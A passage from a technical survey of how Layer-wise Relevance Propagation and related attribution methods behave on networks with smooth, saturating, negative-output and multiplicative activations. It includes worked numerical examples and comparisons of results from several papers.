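Sixt and Landgraf showed that the Taylor argument does not justify LRP on smooth networks, but they did not measure what happens to the heatmaps. In *A unified view of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues had already trained the same small digit classifiers with ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and softplus, and found that LRP failed on the sigmoid and softplus networks. An identity that holds for every activation function likely explains the failure.

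### A ratio in place of each derivative

LRP-0, as we saw earlier, is gradient × input with each derivative $g'(z)$ replaced by the ratio $g(z)/z$. Written out for a whole network, the relevance of input $i$ is

$$R_i = x_i \sum_{\text{paths}} \; \prod w \; \prod \frac{g(z)}{z}$$

The sum runs over all paths from input $i$ to the score, and the products run over the weights and neurons on each path.

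Ancona and colleagues prove this for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent layers, as long as no layer multiplies two signals together. The proof also gives a convenient implementation, since a programmer only has to override the derivative of the activation function in backpropagation.

*A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* credits Shrikumar and colleagues (2016) with showing that LRP-0 equals gradient × input on ReLU networks. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) show in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* that the equality still holds when the network also contains max-pooling.

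The identity holds only if the denominator includes the bias. Leaving the bias out conserves relevance exactly, but the ratio becomes $g(z)/(z - b)$, which can be very large even for ReLU. For example, if a ReLU neuron's contributions add up to 0.01 and its bias is 1, its output is 1.01 and the ratio is 101.

### Credit for a saturated neuron

Each cell of the table gives the ratio first and the derivative second.

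| Function | $z = 3$ | $z = 1$ | $z = 0.1$ | $z = -0.1$ | $z = -3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| tanh | 0.332 / 0.010 | 0.762 / 0.420 | 0.997 / 0.990 | 0.997 / 0.990 | 0.332 / 0.010 |
| SiLU | 0.953 / 1.088 | 0.731 / 0.928 | 0.525 / 0.550 | 0.475 / 0.450 | 0.047 / −0.088 |
| Sigmoid | 0.318 / 0.045 | 0.731 / 0.197 | 5.25 / 0.249 | −4.75 / 0.249 | −0.016 / 0.045 |
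| Softplus | 1.016 / 0.953 | 1.313 / 0.731 | 7.44 / 0.525 | −6.44 / 0.475 | −0.016 / 0.047 |

For tanh, the derivative and the ratio of activation to pre-activation are nearly equal near zero, but they diverge as the neuron saturates. At a pre-activation of 3, the ratio is more than thirty times the derivative. The derivative is the slope at that point, where tanh is almost flat. Because tanh(0) = 0, the ratio is the average slope between zero and that point.

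Suppose the pre-activation of 3 comes from contributions of 2 and 1. The neuron's output is 0.995.

| | First input | Second input | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 0.663 | 0.332 | 0.995 |
| Gradient × input | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| Drop in output when set to zero | 0.233 | 0.031 | 0.995 |

Gradient × input assigns almost no relevance to two inputs that together bring a neuron's output close to its maximum. LRP-0 matches their joint effect exactly but overstates the effect of removing only one, since the other can keep the neuron close to saturation by itself.

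No method could match the whole bottom row, because the separate drops add up to 0.264 but the joint drop is 0.995. Ancona and colleagues prove this more generally. They call a method's relevances sensitive of order $n$ if the relevances of any $n$ inputs add up to the change in score when those inputs are set to zero. A method with one number per input can satisfy this for every $n$ only if the model is linear.

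### Sigmoid and softplus near zero

Sigmoid outputs 0.5 and softplus outputs 0.69 when the pre-activation $z$ is zero. LRP-0 divides the output among contributions that sum to $z$, so the ratio of the output to $z$ grows without limit in magnitude as $z$ approaches zero, and changes sign there. For a smooth function that is zero at zero, the ratio instead approaches the slope at the origin, which is 1 for tanh and 0.5 for SiLU.

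Two sigmoid neurons differ only slightly. The first receives contributions of 1 and −0.9 and outputs 0.525, while the second receives 0.9 and −1 and outputs 0.475. The last row shows how much the output falls when each contribution is removed.

| | Contribution of 1 | Contribution of −0.9 | Contribution of 0.9 | Contribution of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 5.25 | −4.72 | −4.28 | 4.75 |
| Gradient × input | 0.249 | −0.224 | 0.224 | −0.249 |
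| Effect of removal | 0.236 | −0.206 | 0.206 | −0.236 |

For the first neuron, LRP-0 gives values with the right signs but more than twenty times too large. For the second, both signs are wrong as well. Conservation holds exactly in both cases.

The stabiliser $\varepsilon$ solves only part of this problem. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the sigmoid ratio can still reach about 50. A much larger $\varepsilon$ would keep the ratio's magnitude small, but the ratio would still be negative for every neuron with a negative pre-activation. Such a neuron has a positive output, so an input that raised that output gets relevance of the wrong sign. Tanh avoids this because its output has the same sign as its pre-activation.

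Near-zero pre-activations are also common. If a layer's pre-activations followed a standard normal distribution, about 8% would lie between −0.1 and 0.1. In a layer of 512 neurons, about 40 would then have a sigmoid ratio of at least 4.75 in absolute value. These ratios multiply along each path through the network.

### Subtracting the reference output

Sigmoid is a shifted and rescaled tanh:

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2} \tanh\left(\frac{z}{2}\right)$$

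Moving the constant 0.5 into the biases of the next layer would give a network that computes exactly the same scores. Its activation function would be zero at zero, and its ratio would never exceed 0.25. LRP-0 can therefore give very different heatmaps for two versions of the same function, and only one of the heatmaps is usable.

DeepLIFT, the method that compares each activation with its value for a reference input, makes this correction automatically. Ancona and colleagues show that the version they study, known as the Rescale rule, also replaces the derivative in the chain rule, this time with

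$$\frac{g(z) - g(\bar{z})}{z - \bar{z}}$$

where $\bar{z}$ is the neuron's pre-activation for the reference input. The final step multiplies by the difference between the input and the reference. For a sigmoid neuron with $z = 0.1$ and $\bar{z} = 0$, the factor is 0.25 instead of 5.25. It assigns the contributions of 1 and −0.9 relevances of 0.250 and −0.225, close to their actual effects. These add up to 0.025, the difference from the reference output, so DeepLIFT leaves the constant 0.5 unexplained instead of forcing it onto the inputs.

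DeepLIFT with an all-zero reference input agrees with LRP-0 if the network has no biases and its activation function is zero at zero, because every reference pre-activation is then zero. With biases, the two methods can differ even for tanh. For example, a tanh neuron whose contributions add up to 1 and whose bias is 1 has a pre-activation of 2 and a reference pre-activation of 1. Its LRP-0 factor is 0.482 and its DeepLIFT factor is 0.202.

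Ancona and colleagues also suggest replacing the ratio with the slope at the origin when the pre-activation is close to zero. For a sigmoid neuron, this would replace the most extreme ratios with 0.25. The ratio would still be negative for negative pre-activations further from zero, so some signs would remain wrong.

### Digit classifiers with four activation functions

Ancona and colleagues trained two kinds of MNIST network, each with four different activation functions. The fully connected one has two hidden layers of 512 neurons. The convolutional one has two convolutional layers, max-pooling and a layer of 128 neurons. All eight networks reached test accuracies between 97.9% and 99.1%, so poor training can't explain a bad heatmap.

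They deleted the pixels one at a time by setting them to zero, first in order of decreasing relevance and then of increasing relevance, and recorded how the score of the target digit changed. Testing both orders checks the signs of the relevance scores as well as their ranking, because deleting pixels with negative relevance should raise the target digit's score. Pixel values ran from −1 for background to 1 for a stroke, so deleted pixels became grey, and real digits rarely contain large grey areas.

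They compared the epsilon-rule, with $\varepsilon$ only large enough to prevent division by zero, with five other methods and a random order. On the ReLU networks it matched gradient × input, as it must. On the sigmoid and softplus networks it diverged from the other methods and failed to produce meaningful results, with the relevance concentrated on a few pixels. They suspect that the very large ratios near zero are the cause. (One sentence in the paper names tanh instead of softplus among the failures, but tanh is zero at zero and the results section lists only sigmoid and softplus.)

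DeepLIFT correlated very closely with integrated gradients, a method that averages the derivative along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one. This is expected if each neuron's average slope summarises its behaviour along that line well. The two methods did not correlate closely only on a network that multiplies signals together.

These results clearly separate activation functions that are zero at zero from the others. They are less useful for deciding whether LRP-0 improves on gradient × input on a tanh network, which the 2015 comparison by eye left open. Ancona and colleagues report curves for each method but do not discuss tanh separately.

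### A comparison from 2026

Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2026) report numerical results for tanh in *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient*. They trained networks with ReLU, SiLU, tanh and sigmoid on bank-loan records, MNIST and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The networks for bank-loan records and MNIST had a single hidden layer of 20 neurons. For Imagenette, they used a small convolutional network and explained only 100 images.

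Their score measures how well a heatmap separates useful inputs from useless ones. Each step takes the classifier's accuracy after deleting the least relevant $k$% of the inputs, subtracts its accuracy after deleting all the others instead, divides the difference by the original accuracy, and multiplies the result by $k/100$. If a classifier with 90% accuracy stays at 90% without the less relevant half of its inputs and drops to 18% without the more relevant half, the value at $k = 50$ is 0.4, compared with an ideal of 0.5. An ideal heatmap scores 1 when all the steps are combined, but scores can exceed 1 when deleting unhelpful inputs makes the classifier more accurate.

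Each cell gives the scores for gradient × input, LRP-0 and integrated gradients, in that order.

| Activation | Bank loans | MNIST | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.54 / 0.54 / 0.55 | 0.91 / 0.91 / 0.95 | 0.65 / 0.65 / 0.86 |
| SiLU | 0.49 / 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.90 / 0.92 / 0.94 | 0.86 / 0.88 / 0.92 |
| tanh | 0.59 / 0.60 / 0.60 | 1.52 / 1.74 / 1.77 | 0.66 / 0.91 / 0.83 |
| Sigmoid | 0.65 / 0.08 / 0.66 | 0.96 / 0.40 / 1.08 | no usable network |

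The informative comparison is between gradient × input and LRP-0 within a cell, because both explain the same trained network and differ only in that gradient × input uses the derivative and LRP-0 uses the ratio. With ReLU there is no difference. With SiLU, LRP-0 is ahead by at most 0.02, which is too little to interpret without repeated training runs. With tanh it is ahead by 0.22 on MNIST and 0.25 on Imagenette, and with sigmoid it is behind by more than 0.5 on both datasets.

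The tanh result on MNIST is somewhat suspect because that network classified only 53% of the digits correctly, whereas Ancona and colleagues' tanh networks reached 98%. The Imagenette result is more convincing, since that network had 96% accuracy on the evaluated images, although these came from the training data. It is also the only result where LRP-0 clearly beat integrated gradients. LRP-0's advantage over gradient × input is consistent with the saturation argument, but Oliva and Lago-Fernández did not record how many neurons were saturated.

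The deletion test favours the ratio. On the bank-loan and MNIST data, deleting an input sets it to zero, and for a function that is zero at zero, the ratio describes the average change between zero and the present value. Replacing inputs with something other than zero might reduce this advantage. Oliva and Lago-Fernández were testing their own evaluation score, so they had no particular interest in LRP doing well. The sigmoid failure is still hard to dismiss, because it appears in both studies and the formula predicts it.

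### ResNet-50 with six activation functions

Han, Kim and Kwak (2024) made the largest comparison of this kind in *Respect the Model*. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The activation functions were ReLU, leaky ReLU, tanh, GELU, Swish (another name for SiLU) and ELU, which equals $z$ for positive $z$ and $e^z - 1$ otherwise. All six output zero when the input is zero, so the experiment does not test the failure seen with sigmoid and softplus.

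To measure fidelity, they set 200 randomly chosen pixels to zero and record the fall in the class score and the total relevance of those pixels. The fidelity score is the correlation between the two over many random choices, so 1 would be perfect and 0 no better than chance.

| | ReLU | Leaky ReLU | ELU | GELU | Swish | tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network accuracy | 0.780 | 0.785 | 0.746 | 0.767 | 0.756 | 0.685 |
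| Guided backpropagation | 0.064 | 0.001 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.015 | 0.028 |
| Gradient × input | −0.010 | −0.005 | −0.007 | −0.004 | −0.024 | −0.006 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.006 | −0.001 | 0.015 | −0.007 | −0.008 | 0.014 |
| LRP, z-plus rule | 0.039 | – | – | – | – | – |
| SmoothGrad | −0.012 | −0.014 | 0.026 | −0.009 | −0.023 | −0.017 |
| Full-Grad | 0.038 | 0.029 | 0.209 | 0.095 | 0.171 | 0.107 |
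| Grad-CAM | 0.005 | −0.004 | −0.014 | −0.001 | 0.042 | 0.002 |
| Score-CAM | 0.013 | 0.031 | 0.052 | 0.010 | 0.061 | 0.017 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.020 | 0.003 | 0.024 | 0.033 | 0.015 | 0.012 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.028 | 0.017 |
| LayerCAM | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.042 | 0.007 | 0.018 | −0.001 |
| SRD | 0.078 | 0.065 | 0.214 | 0.128 | 0.194 | 0.115 |

Guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and Full-Grad modify the plain derivative. The methods with CAM in their names weight the feature maps of a convolutional layer. Sharing Ratio Decomposition (SRD), the method Han and colleagues proposed, has the highest score in every column.

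Like LRP, SRD divides relevance into shares that add up to 1. But it treats all the channels at one position of the image as a single vector and calculates the shares from the values before the activation function. This lets it run on all six networks without a new rule for each.

The only LRP variant in the comparison is the z-plus rule, and only on the ReLU network. LRP-0 is well defined for all six functions and would have been easy to add, though the dashes could suggest that LRP can't handle the others. The comparison already includes LRP-0's score for the ReLU network, where it equals gradient × input, which scored −0.010. Han and colleagues do describe a version of their own method that uses single neurons instead of vectors as equivalent to LRP-0, but they judged it from example pictures, which were noisy. A follow-up, *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026), reprints the same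 numbers with the same gaps.

So the experiment provides very little evidence about LRP on other activation functions. Most of the correlations are also close to zero, including all those for gradient × input, and when two methods are both near chance, their ranking may not mean much.

### Why scores from different networks don't compare

Each column of the table belongs to a separately trained network, which may rely on different features of the images. Full-Grad scores 0.209 with ELU and 0.038 with ReLU, but this doesn't necessarily mean that ELU makes the network easier to explain. The tanh network is also almost ten percentage points less accurate than the ReLU one.

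Leaky ReLU is nearly the same function as ReLU and gave nearly the same accuracy, so comparing the two networks shows roughly how much scores vary for reasons other than the activation function. SRD and Full-Grad change little between them, so their much higher scores with ELU and Swish may be a real effect. However, guided backpropagation's score falls from 0.064 to 0.001. Training each version several times would show how much of this variation is chance, but the table has only one score per method and activation function.

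Another problem is that even perfect heatmaps can score differently on different models. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two linear models, each with four inputs all equal to 1. The correct relevances are (0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4) for the first model and (0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2) for the second. Deleting inputs from the most relevant down lowers the output by an average of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. The second model's heatmap scores better because that model relies mostly on one input.

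The way a model combines its inputs has a similar effect. Edin and colleagues compare two models built from logical operations and find that the best possible score is 0.6 when either of two inputs is enough and 0.925 when both are necessary. They name activation functions as one source of such interactions in real networks. In the saturated tanh neuron above, for example, either input is nearly enough on its own, whereas an active ReLU neuron would respond to the loss of each input separately.

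To correct for this, they find the best and worst scores that any ordering of the inputs could achieve on the given network, and rescale the heatmap's score between these limits. Trying every ordering is feasible only for about a dozen inputs, so they use an approximate search for longer texts. Neither Han and colleagues nor Oliva and Lago-Fernández rescale their scores this way, though the latter state that their scores are comparable only within one model. Rescaling would not solve the other problem, that retrained networks may have learned different things.

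*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) trains networks with blurred versions of ReLU and reduces the blur step by step, which is better controlled than switching between unrelated functions. It studies gradients, which show more fine-grained variation as the function approaches ReLU. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that replacing ReLU with softplus, and max-pooling with a smooth equivalent, makes gradient-based explanations more robust and improves a measure of their accuracy. Softplus can therefore help explanations based on the derivative while ruining those based on the ratio.

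For LRP, a cleaner experiment would keep the trained weights and change only the activation function, for example by replacing ReLU with a sharpened softplus, $\frac{1}{t}\ln(1 + e^{tz})$. With $t = 10$ this function stays within 0.07 of ReLU, and larger values of $t$ bring it as close as one likes, so the predictions can stay almost the same. But its ratio of output to input at $z$ equals that of ordinary softplus at $tz$. Ordinary softplus has a ratio of 7.44 at a pre-activation of 0.1, and the sharpened version with $t = 10$ has the same ratio at 0.01. Sharpening therefore makes extreme ratios rarer but not smaller, so a few neurons could still distort the LRP-0 heatmap even when the network's scores are almost identical to those of the ReLU original.

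## GELU and SiLU: activations that output small negative values

GELU and SiLU output zero when their input is zero, so they avoid the failure seen with sigmoid and softplus. But they output small negative numbers for negative pre-activations, which causes trouble because the z-plus rule is designed for layers whose inputs are all zero or positive. BERT, GPT-2 and the original vision transformers use GELU. Many newer language models use SiLU inside a unit that multiplies SiLU's output by a second learned signal.

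### What negative inputs do to the z-plus rule

A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between words or image patches, with feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. A feed-forward layer has a linear step, the activation function and a second linear step, so the neurons in the second linear step receive GELU's outputs. One of these neurons might have inputs 1, −0.15 and −0.15, with weights 0.1, 0.8 and −4. Negative inputs of this size are not unusual, since GELU outputs −0.15 or less for every pre-activation between about −1.09 and −0.47.

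| | First input | Second input | Third input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 0.1 | −0.12 | 0.6 |
| LRP-0 | 0.17 | −0.21 | 1.03 |
| z-plus rule | −5 | 6 | 0 |
| z-plus rule, negative inputs set to zero | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Positive contributions only | 0.14 | 0 | 0.86 |

The pre-activation is 0.58, nearly all of it from the third input, whose negative value and negative weight give a positive product. The z-plus rule drops this input because its weight is negative. The other two contributions add up to only −0.02, and dividing each by that sum gives shares of −5 and 6. Both shares have the wrong sign, but they would still pass a conservation check because they add up to 1.

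The gamma-rule also goes wrong if it uses the signs of the weights. Its denominator for this neuron is $0.58 - 0.02\gamma$, which reaches zero at $\gamma = 29$. At $\gamma = 28$ the shares are 145, −174 and 30. This problem does not occur when the inputs come from a ReLU layer and the pre-activation is positive, because raising $\gamma$ then never shrinks the denominator.

Layer normalisation also gives linear layers in a transformer negative inputs. It usually comes before the first linear step and subtracts the mean from its values, so many of its outputs are negative, often with much larger magnitudes than GELU's negative outputs. Replacing GELU with ReLU would therefore not make the z-plus rule safe throughout the network.

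### Keeping only the positive contributions

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) gives the best-known fix, which selects inputs by the sign of their contribution instead of the sign of their weight. This is the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. In the example, the shares become 1/7, 0 and 6/7, so the third input now receives most of the relevance. The denominator also can't come close to zero through cancellation. Bach and colleagues had already sorted contributions by their own sign in 2015, so the problem arose only with later versions that sorted by the sign of the weight.

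The repair keeps contributions of one sign and discards those of the opposite sign. The second input therefore gets zero relevance, even though it lowered the pre-activation by 0.12. The shares are also never negative and add up to 1, and under these conditions heatmaps for different classes converge.

The error is worse for neurons with negative pre-activations, and it is the same error that occurs with tanh. Suppose a GELU neuron's contributions are 0.25 and −1, so its pre-activation is −0.75 and its output is −0.170. The contribution of −1 makes the output negative, since without it the neuron would output 0.150. The repaired rule nevertheless assigns all the relevance to the contribution of 0.25.

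*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi et al., 2024) avoids this with a gamma-rule that gives extra weight to positive contributions if the pre-activation is positive, and to negative contributions otherwise. In the limit of very large $\gamma$, the formula keeps only the positive contributions for neurons with positive pre-activations. For the other neurons, it keeps only the negative contributions, which is the better choice here. The paper describes this limit as the rule that keeps only positive contributions, which is true only for neurons with positive pre-activations.

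Chefer and colleagues introduce a second correction, for skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. If the two branches contribute 3 and −2 and their sum has a relevance of 1, LRP-0 gives them relevances of 3 and −2. With stronger cancellation, these numbers can become very large. The correction rescales each branch's total relevance in proportion to its absolute size, giving 0.6 and 0.4. This keeps the numbers small, but the branch that lowered the sum now receives positive relevance, as if it had raised it. Bach and colleagues had used splitting by absolute size as their example of a misleading explanation.

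### What the vision transformer results can show

Chefer and colleagues tested their full method on ViT-Base, a vision transformer, with the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. At each attention layer, the full method multiplies the relevance of the attention weights by their gradients and keeps the positive products. It then combines the layers by matrix multiplication and does not carry relevance down to the pixels. Attention rollout, an older method, combines the attention weights similarly, but without relevance or gradients.

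The test masks pixels in order of relevance and records the classifier's accuracy as the masked share grows from 10% to 90%. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve as a percentage. A good heatmap has a low value when the most relevant pixels are masked first and a high value when the least relevant are masked first.

| Heatmap | Most relevant first | Least relevant first |
|---|---|---|
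| Older LRP rules, down to the pixels | 41.94 | 43.49 |
| Older LRP rules, stopped at the last attention layer | 19.64 | 50.49 |
| Attention rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| New rules with attention weights instead of gradients | 18.23 | 52.88 |
| New rules with gradients, last attention layer only | 18.01 | 52.43 |
| Full method | 17.03 | 54.16 |

Under the older rules, accuracy fell almost equally fast in both orders, so the ranking of the pixels was hardly better than chance. The new rules look much better in comparison, but stopping the older rules at the last attention layer, without repairing them, removes most of the gap between the first and last rows.

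The effect of the new relevances is easier to see by comparing rollout with the version that uses attention weights instead of gradients, because the main difference is that this version includes relevance. One score improves by 1.8 points and the other gets worse by 0.2. On a separate test of how well the heatmaps outline objects, pixel accuracy rises from 73.5% to 77.7%. These modest gains come from the new propagation as a whole, including the rescaling at skip connections. No comparison changes only the treatment of negative inputs, so the experiment doesn't measure how much that repair contributes.

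The method's sensitivity to the class probably comes from the gradients. The older LRP heatmaps scored the same to within 0.01 whether they explained the predicted class or the correct one, while the full method's scores improved by about one point when it explained the correct class. Achtibat and colleagues report that Chefer's group later got more faithful explanations in layers where one sequence attends to another by leaving out the LRP relevances and using only attention weights and gradients.

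### The claim that LRP assumes ReLU

Chefer and colleagues introduce their repair by stating that LRP assumes ReLU activations, and others have repeated this claim. *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (Song, Cui and colleagues, 2024) calls LRP incompatible with functions such as GELU that output both positive and negative values, and adopts the same repair.

The claim holds for the z-plus rule and the Taylor derivation behind it, but not for LRP-0 or the epsilon-rule. Those two rules don't require inputs of a particular sign, and the 2015 paper offered them for tanh networks too. For the neuron with three inputs, LRP-0 correctly gives the third input the largest share and the second a negative one. Chefer and colleagues' general propagation rule would also be suitable because it reduces to LRP-0 in a linear layer, but they replace it with the positive-only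 version for those layers.

The claim can mislead users into giving up negative relevance unnecessarily. Achtibat and colleagues use the epsilon-rule in the linear layers of language models and report no visible noise in the heatmaps. Vision transformers do need a rule that favours one sign, but the reason is noise. On ViT-B-16, Achtibat and colleagues compared the epsilon-rule with their sign-dependent gamma-rule in an LRP method that treats attention weights as constants. The area between the curves for deleting the least and the most relevant parts first was 2.53 with the epsilon-rule and 6.06 with the gamma-rule. The gamma-rule's advantage depends on tuning $\gamma$ to the model and dataset.

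### The identity rule as a fixed gate

The rules so far divide relevance among the inputs of a linear step, but relevance must also pass through the activation function. An activation function has one input and one output, so there is nothing to divide. Achtibat and colleagues therefore pass relevance through unchanged, which they call the identity rule, as Samek and colleagues had done in 2015.

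For GELU, the rule amounts to a simple approximation. GELU multiplies the pre-activation by a gate, $\Phi(z)$, which is between 0 and 1. Suppose the gate keeps its value $s = \Phi(z)$ from the forward pass and no longer responds to the input. The neuron then computes $a = s z$, which is linear and has no bias, and LRP-0 gives

$$R_z = \frac{s z}{a}\, R_a = R_a$$

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) implements the rule by marking the gate as a constant in the software and running ordinary backpropagation. The backward pass then multiplies by $s = g(z)/z$ instead of the derivative $g'(z)$. SiLU works the same way, with the sigmoid function as its gate.

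| $z$ | −2 | −1 | −0.75 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU output | −0.046 | −0.159 | −0.170 | 0 | 0.841 | 1.954 |
| Gate | 0.023 | 0.159 | 0.227 | 0.5 | 0.841 | 0.977 |
| Derivative | −0.085 | −0.083 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 1.083 | 1.085 |

GELU reaches its minimum near $z = -0.75$, where the gate is 0.23 and the derivative is practically zero. A neuron at this point still outputs −0.17, so a connecting weight of −4 raises the next pre-activation by 0.68. Gradient × input assigns practically no relevance to the neuron's inputs, while the identity rule passes on all of the neuron's relevance. SiLU behaves similarly at its minimum near −1.28, where its gate is 0.22.

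The argument that there is no relevance to divide among inputs would apply to any activation function with a single input, but Achtibat and colleagues warn that the identity rule becomes unstable when a function gives a non-zero output for an input of zero. This warning applies to sigmoid and softplus but not to GELU or SiLU, which output zero for an input of zero.

### What a fixed gate leaves out

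An input to a GELU neuron acts in two ways. It changes the number that passes through the gate, and it opens or closes the gate. The derivative has one term for each effect:

$$g'(z) = \Phi(z) + z\,\varphi(z)$$

Here $\varphi$ is the standard normal density, the derivative of $\Phi$. The identity rule keeps the first term and drops the second. For positive pre-activations, the second term makes the derivative larger than the gate, so gradient × input assigns more relevance than the neuron has. At $z = 1$, it assigns 1.083 for an output of 0.841. Near GELU's minimum, the two terms nearly cancel.

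The neuron with contributions of 0.25 and −1 shows what can go wrong without the second term. Suppose its relevance equals its output, −0.170. The last row shows how much the presence of each contribution changes the output.

| | Contribution of 0.25 | Contribution of −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed gate | 0.057 | −0.227 |
| Gradient × input | 0.000 | −0.001 |
| Actual effect | −0.011 | −0.320 |

The first input lowered the output slightly, because it moved the pre-activation from −1 to −0.75 and GELU is decreasing over that range. With a fixed gate, however, this input appears to have raised the output. GELU violates the first of Bach and colleagues' two conditions, that an activation function should increase monotonically. For the second input, which matters much more, the fixed gate is still far better than gradient × input.

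The error is small for a single neuron, since GELU varies by only 0.17 over the range where it decreases. But a large weight in the next layer can magnify the error, and errors can add up across the thousands of neurons in a feed-forward layer.

### Measurements with sharper and softer gates

Most tests of the identity rule change several other rules at the same time. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used LRP to predict the effect of activation patching, an experiment that replaces part of a language model's internal activity with activity from another prompt. On 100 pairs of prompts, the correlation between predicted and real effects for the outputs of GPT-2 Large's feed-forward layers was 0.956 with LRP and 0.006 with ordinary gradients. But their LRP rules also hold attention weights and the scale in layer normalisation constant, so the identity rule's own share of the improvement is unknown.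 They cite earlier work that attributes much of the gradient's failure in other parts of the network to layer normalisation.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) includes a test that varies only the GELU gate. The paper treats a network as a linear map whose coefficients depend on the input. Its method holds these coefficients fixed and carries the output back through the map, so a GELU neuron multiplies the backward signal by its gate, as under the identity rule. Unlike LRP, the method does not multiply the result by the pixel values at the end.

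It can also soften a gate by using $\Phi(z/\tau)$ in the backward pass only. The softening was designed for ReLU's hard on-off gate. With $\tau = 0.6$, a ReLU neuron with a pre-activation of −0.3 passes 31% of the backward signal instead of blocking it. On ResNet-50, softening ReLU and max-pooling reduced infidelity, a measure of how badly the heatmap predicts the effect of altering the image, from 83.3 to 6.0. GELU's gate is already soft, so Satkiewicz and colleagues normally use $\tau = 1$, which leaves it unchanged.

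They also tried a sharper and a softer gate on the Pyramid Vision Transformer, using 1,000 ImageNet images. Attention weights and normalisation statistics stay fixed in all three gate columns, but not for the gradient.

| Measure | Gradient | Sharper gate, $\tau = 0.5$ | GELU's own gate | Softer gate, $\tau = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity (lower is better) | 8.91 | 6.67 | 6.26 | 7.10 |
| Focus (higher is better) | 0.557 | 0.637 | 0.617 | 0.548 |
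| Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | 0.105 | 0.142 | 0.119 | 0.066 |
| Monotonicity correlation (higher is better) | 0.185 | 0.199 | 0.164 | 0.017 |
| Maximum sensitivity (lower is better) | 1.034 | 0.998 | 1.066 | 1.216 |

Focus measures how much of the heatmap falls on the right class in a mosaic of several images. The two correlations compare the heatmap's values with how much the score changes when parts of the image change. Maximum sensitivity measures how much the heatmap changes after a tiny change to the image.

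Softening the GELU gate worsened the results on all five measures. With GELU's own gate, the method did better than the gradient on three measures and worse on two. With the sharper gate, it did better than the gradient on all five, and better than with GELU's own gate on every measure except infidelity.

The sharper gate closely approximates the derivative of GELU. It has the same value and slope at $z = 0$ and never differs from the derivative by more than 0.14, whereas GELU's own gate differs by up to 0.24. The result therefore suggests that restoring most of the term that the identity rule drops can improve a heatmap, and that the gains over the gradient on this network came mainly from the fixed attention weights and normalisation statistics. Satkiewicz and colleagues do not compare the sharper gate with the derivative, and they give no confidence intervals for the changes of gate. The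 result also comes from a single network, and heatmaps multiplied by the pixel values might respond differently.

Tests by Oliva and Lago-Fernández on small SiLU networks give similar evidence. These networks had no attention layers, and the choice between ratio and derivative hardly mattered.

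## Networks that multiply signals: normalisation layers, LSTMs and gated state-space models

The identity rule treats GELU and SiLU as a number multiplied by a fixed gate. Both factors come from the same pre-activation, so how the relevance divides between them does not affect the result. Many networks also multiply signals from different neurons, and the division then determines how much relevance each neuron receives.

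LRP-0 can't determine how to split relevance between two multiplied signals, because it divides relevance in proportion to contributions that add up to the pre-activation, and a product has no such contributions. For example, if a signal of 3 passes through a gate of 0.5, the output is 1.5. Setting either factor to zero lowers the output by 1.5, so the two effects add up to 3, twice the output.

### Four ways to divide a product

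| Split | Signal | Gate | Sum | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the signal | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | The gate is a fixed weight |
| Half each | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | Both factors are equally responsible |
| Proportional to size | 1.29 | 0.21 | 1.5 | The factors are comparable quantities, as in a sum |
| Gradient × input | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | Each factor can take credit for the whole output |

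Giving all the relevance to the signal amounts to comparing the output with a state in which the signal is 0 and the gate is still 0.5. Comparing it with a state in which the gate is closed and the signal is unchanged would give all the relevance to the gate.

The half-each split compares the output with a state in which both factors are zero. A Taylor expansion around that point assigns nothing to either factor, as in the earlier example of $xy$, but the split can be justified with Shapley values. If the factors switch on one after the other, whichever comes second raises the output from 0 to 1.5. Averaging over the two possible orders gives each factor 0.75, which is its Shapley value.

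The proportional split is the least stable. With a signal of −0.4 and a gate of 0.5, the factors sum to 0.1, so their shares are −4 and 5.

### Local renormalisation in early image networks

Some early image classifiers divide each neuron's output by a measure of the activity around it:

$$y_k = \frac{x_k}{\left(1 + b \sum_i x_i^2\right)^c}$$

The sum includes neuron $k$ itself, and the constants $b$ and $c$ set how strong the suppression is. The simplest treatment is the all-to-the-signal split, which bypasses the layer and passes all of $y_k$'s relevance to $x_k$.

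Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, wanted the neighbours to receive relevance too. They compare the actual input with one in which all the neighbours are silent. At that reference point, the slopes with respect to the neighbours are zero, so an ordinary expansion there would still give them nothing. They therefore take the slopes at the actual input:

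$$y_k \approx \frac{x_k}{(1 + b x_k^2)^c} - 2bc \sum_{j \ne k} \frac{x_k x_j^2}{\left(1 + b \sum_i x_i^2\right)^{c+1}}$$

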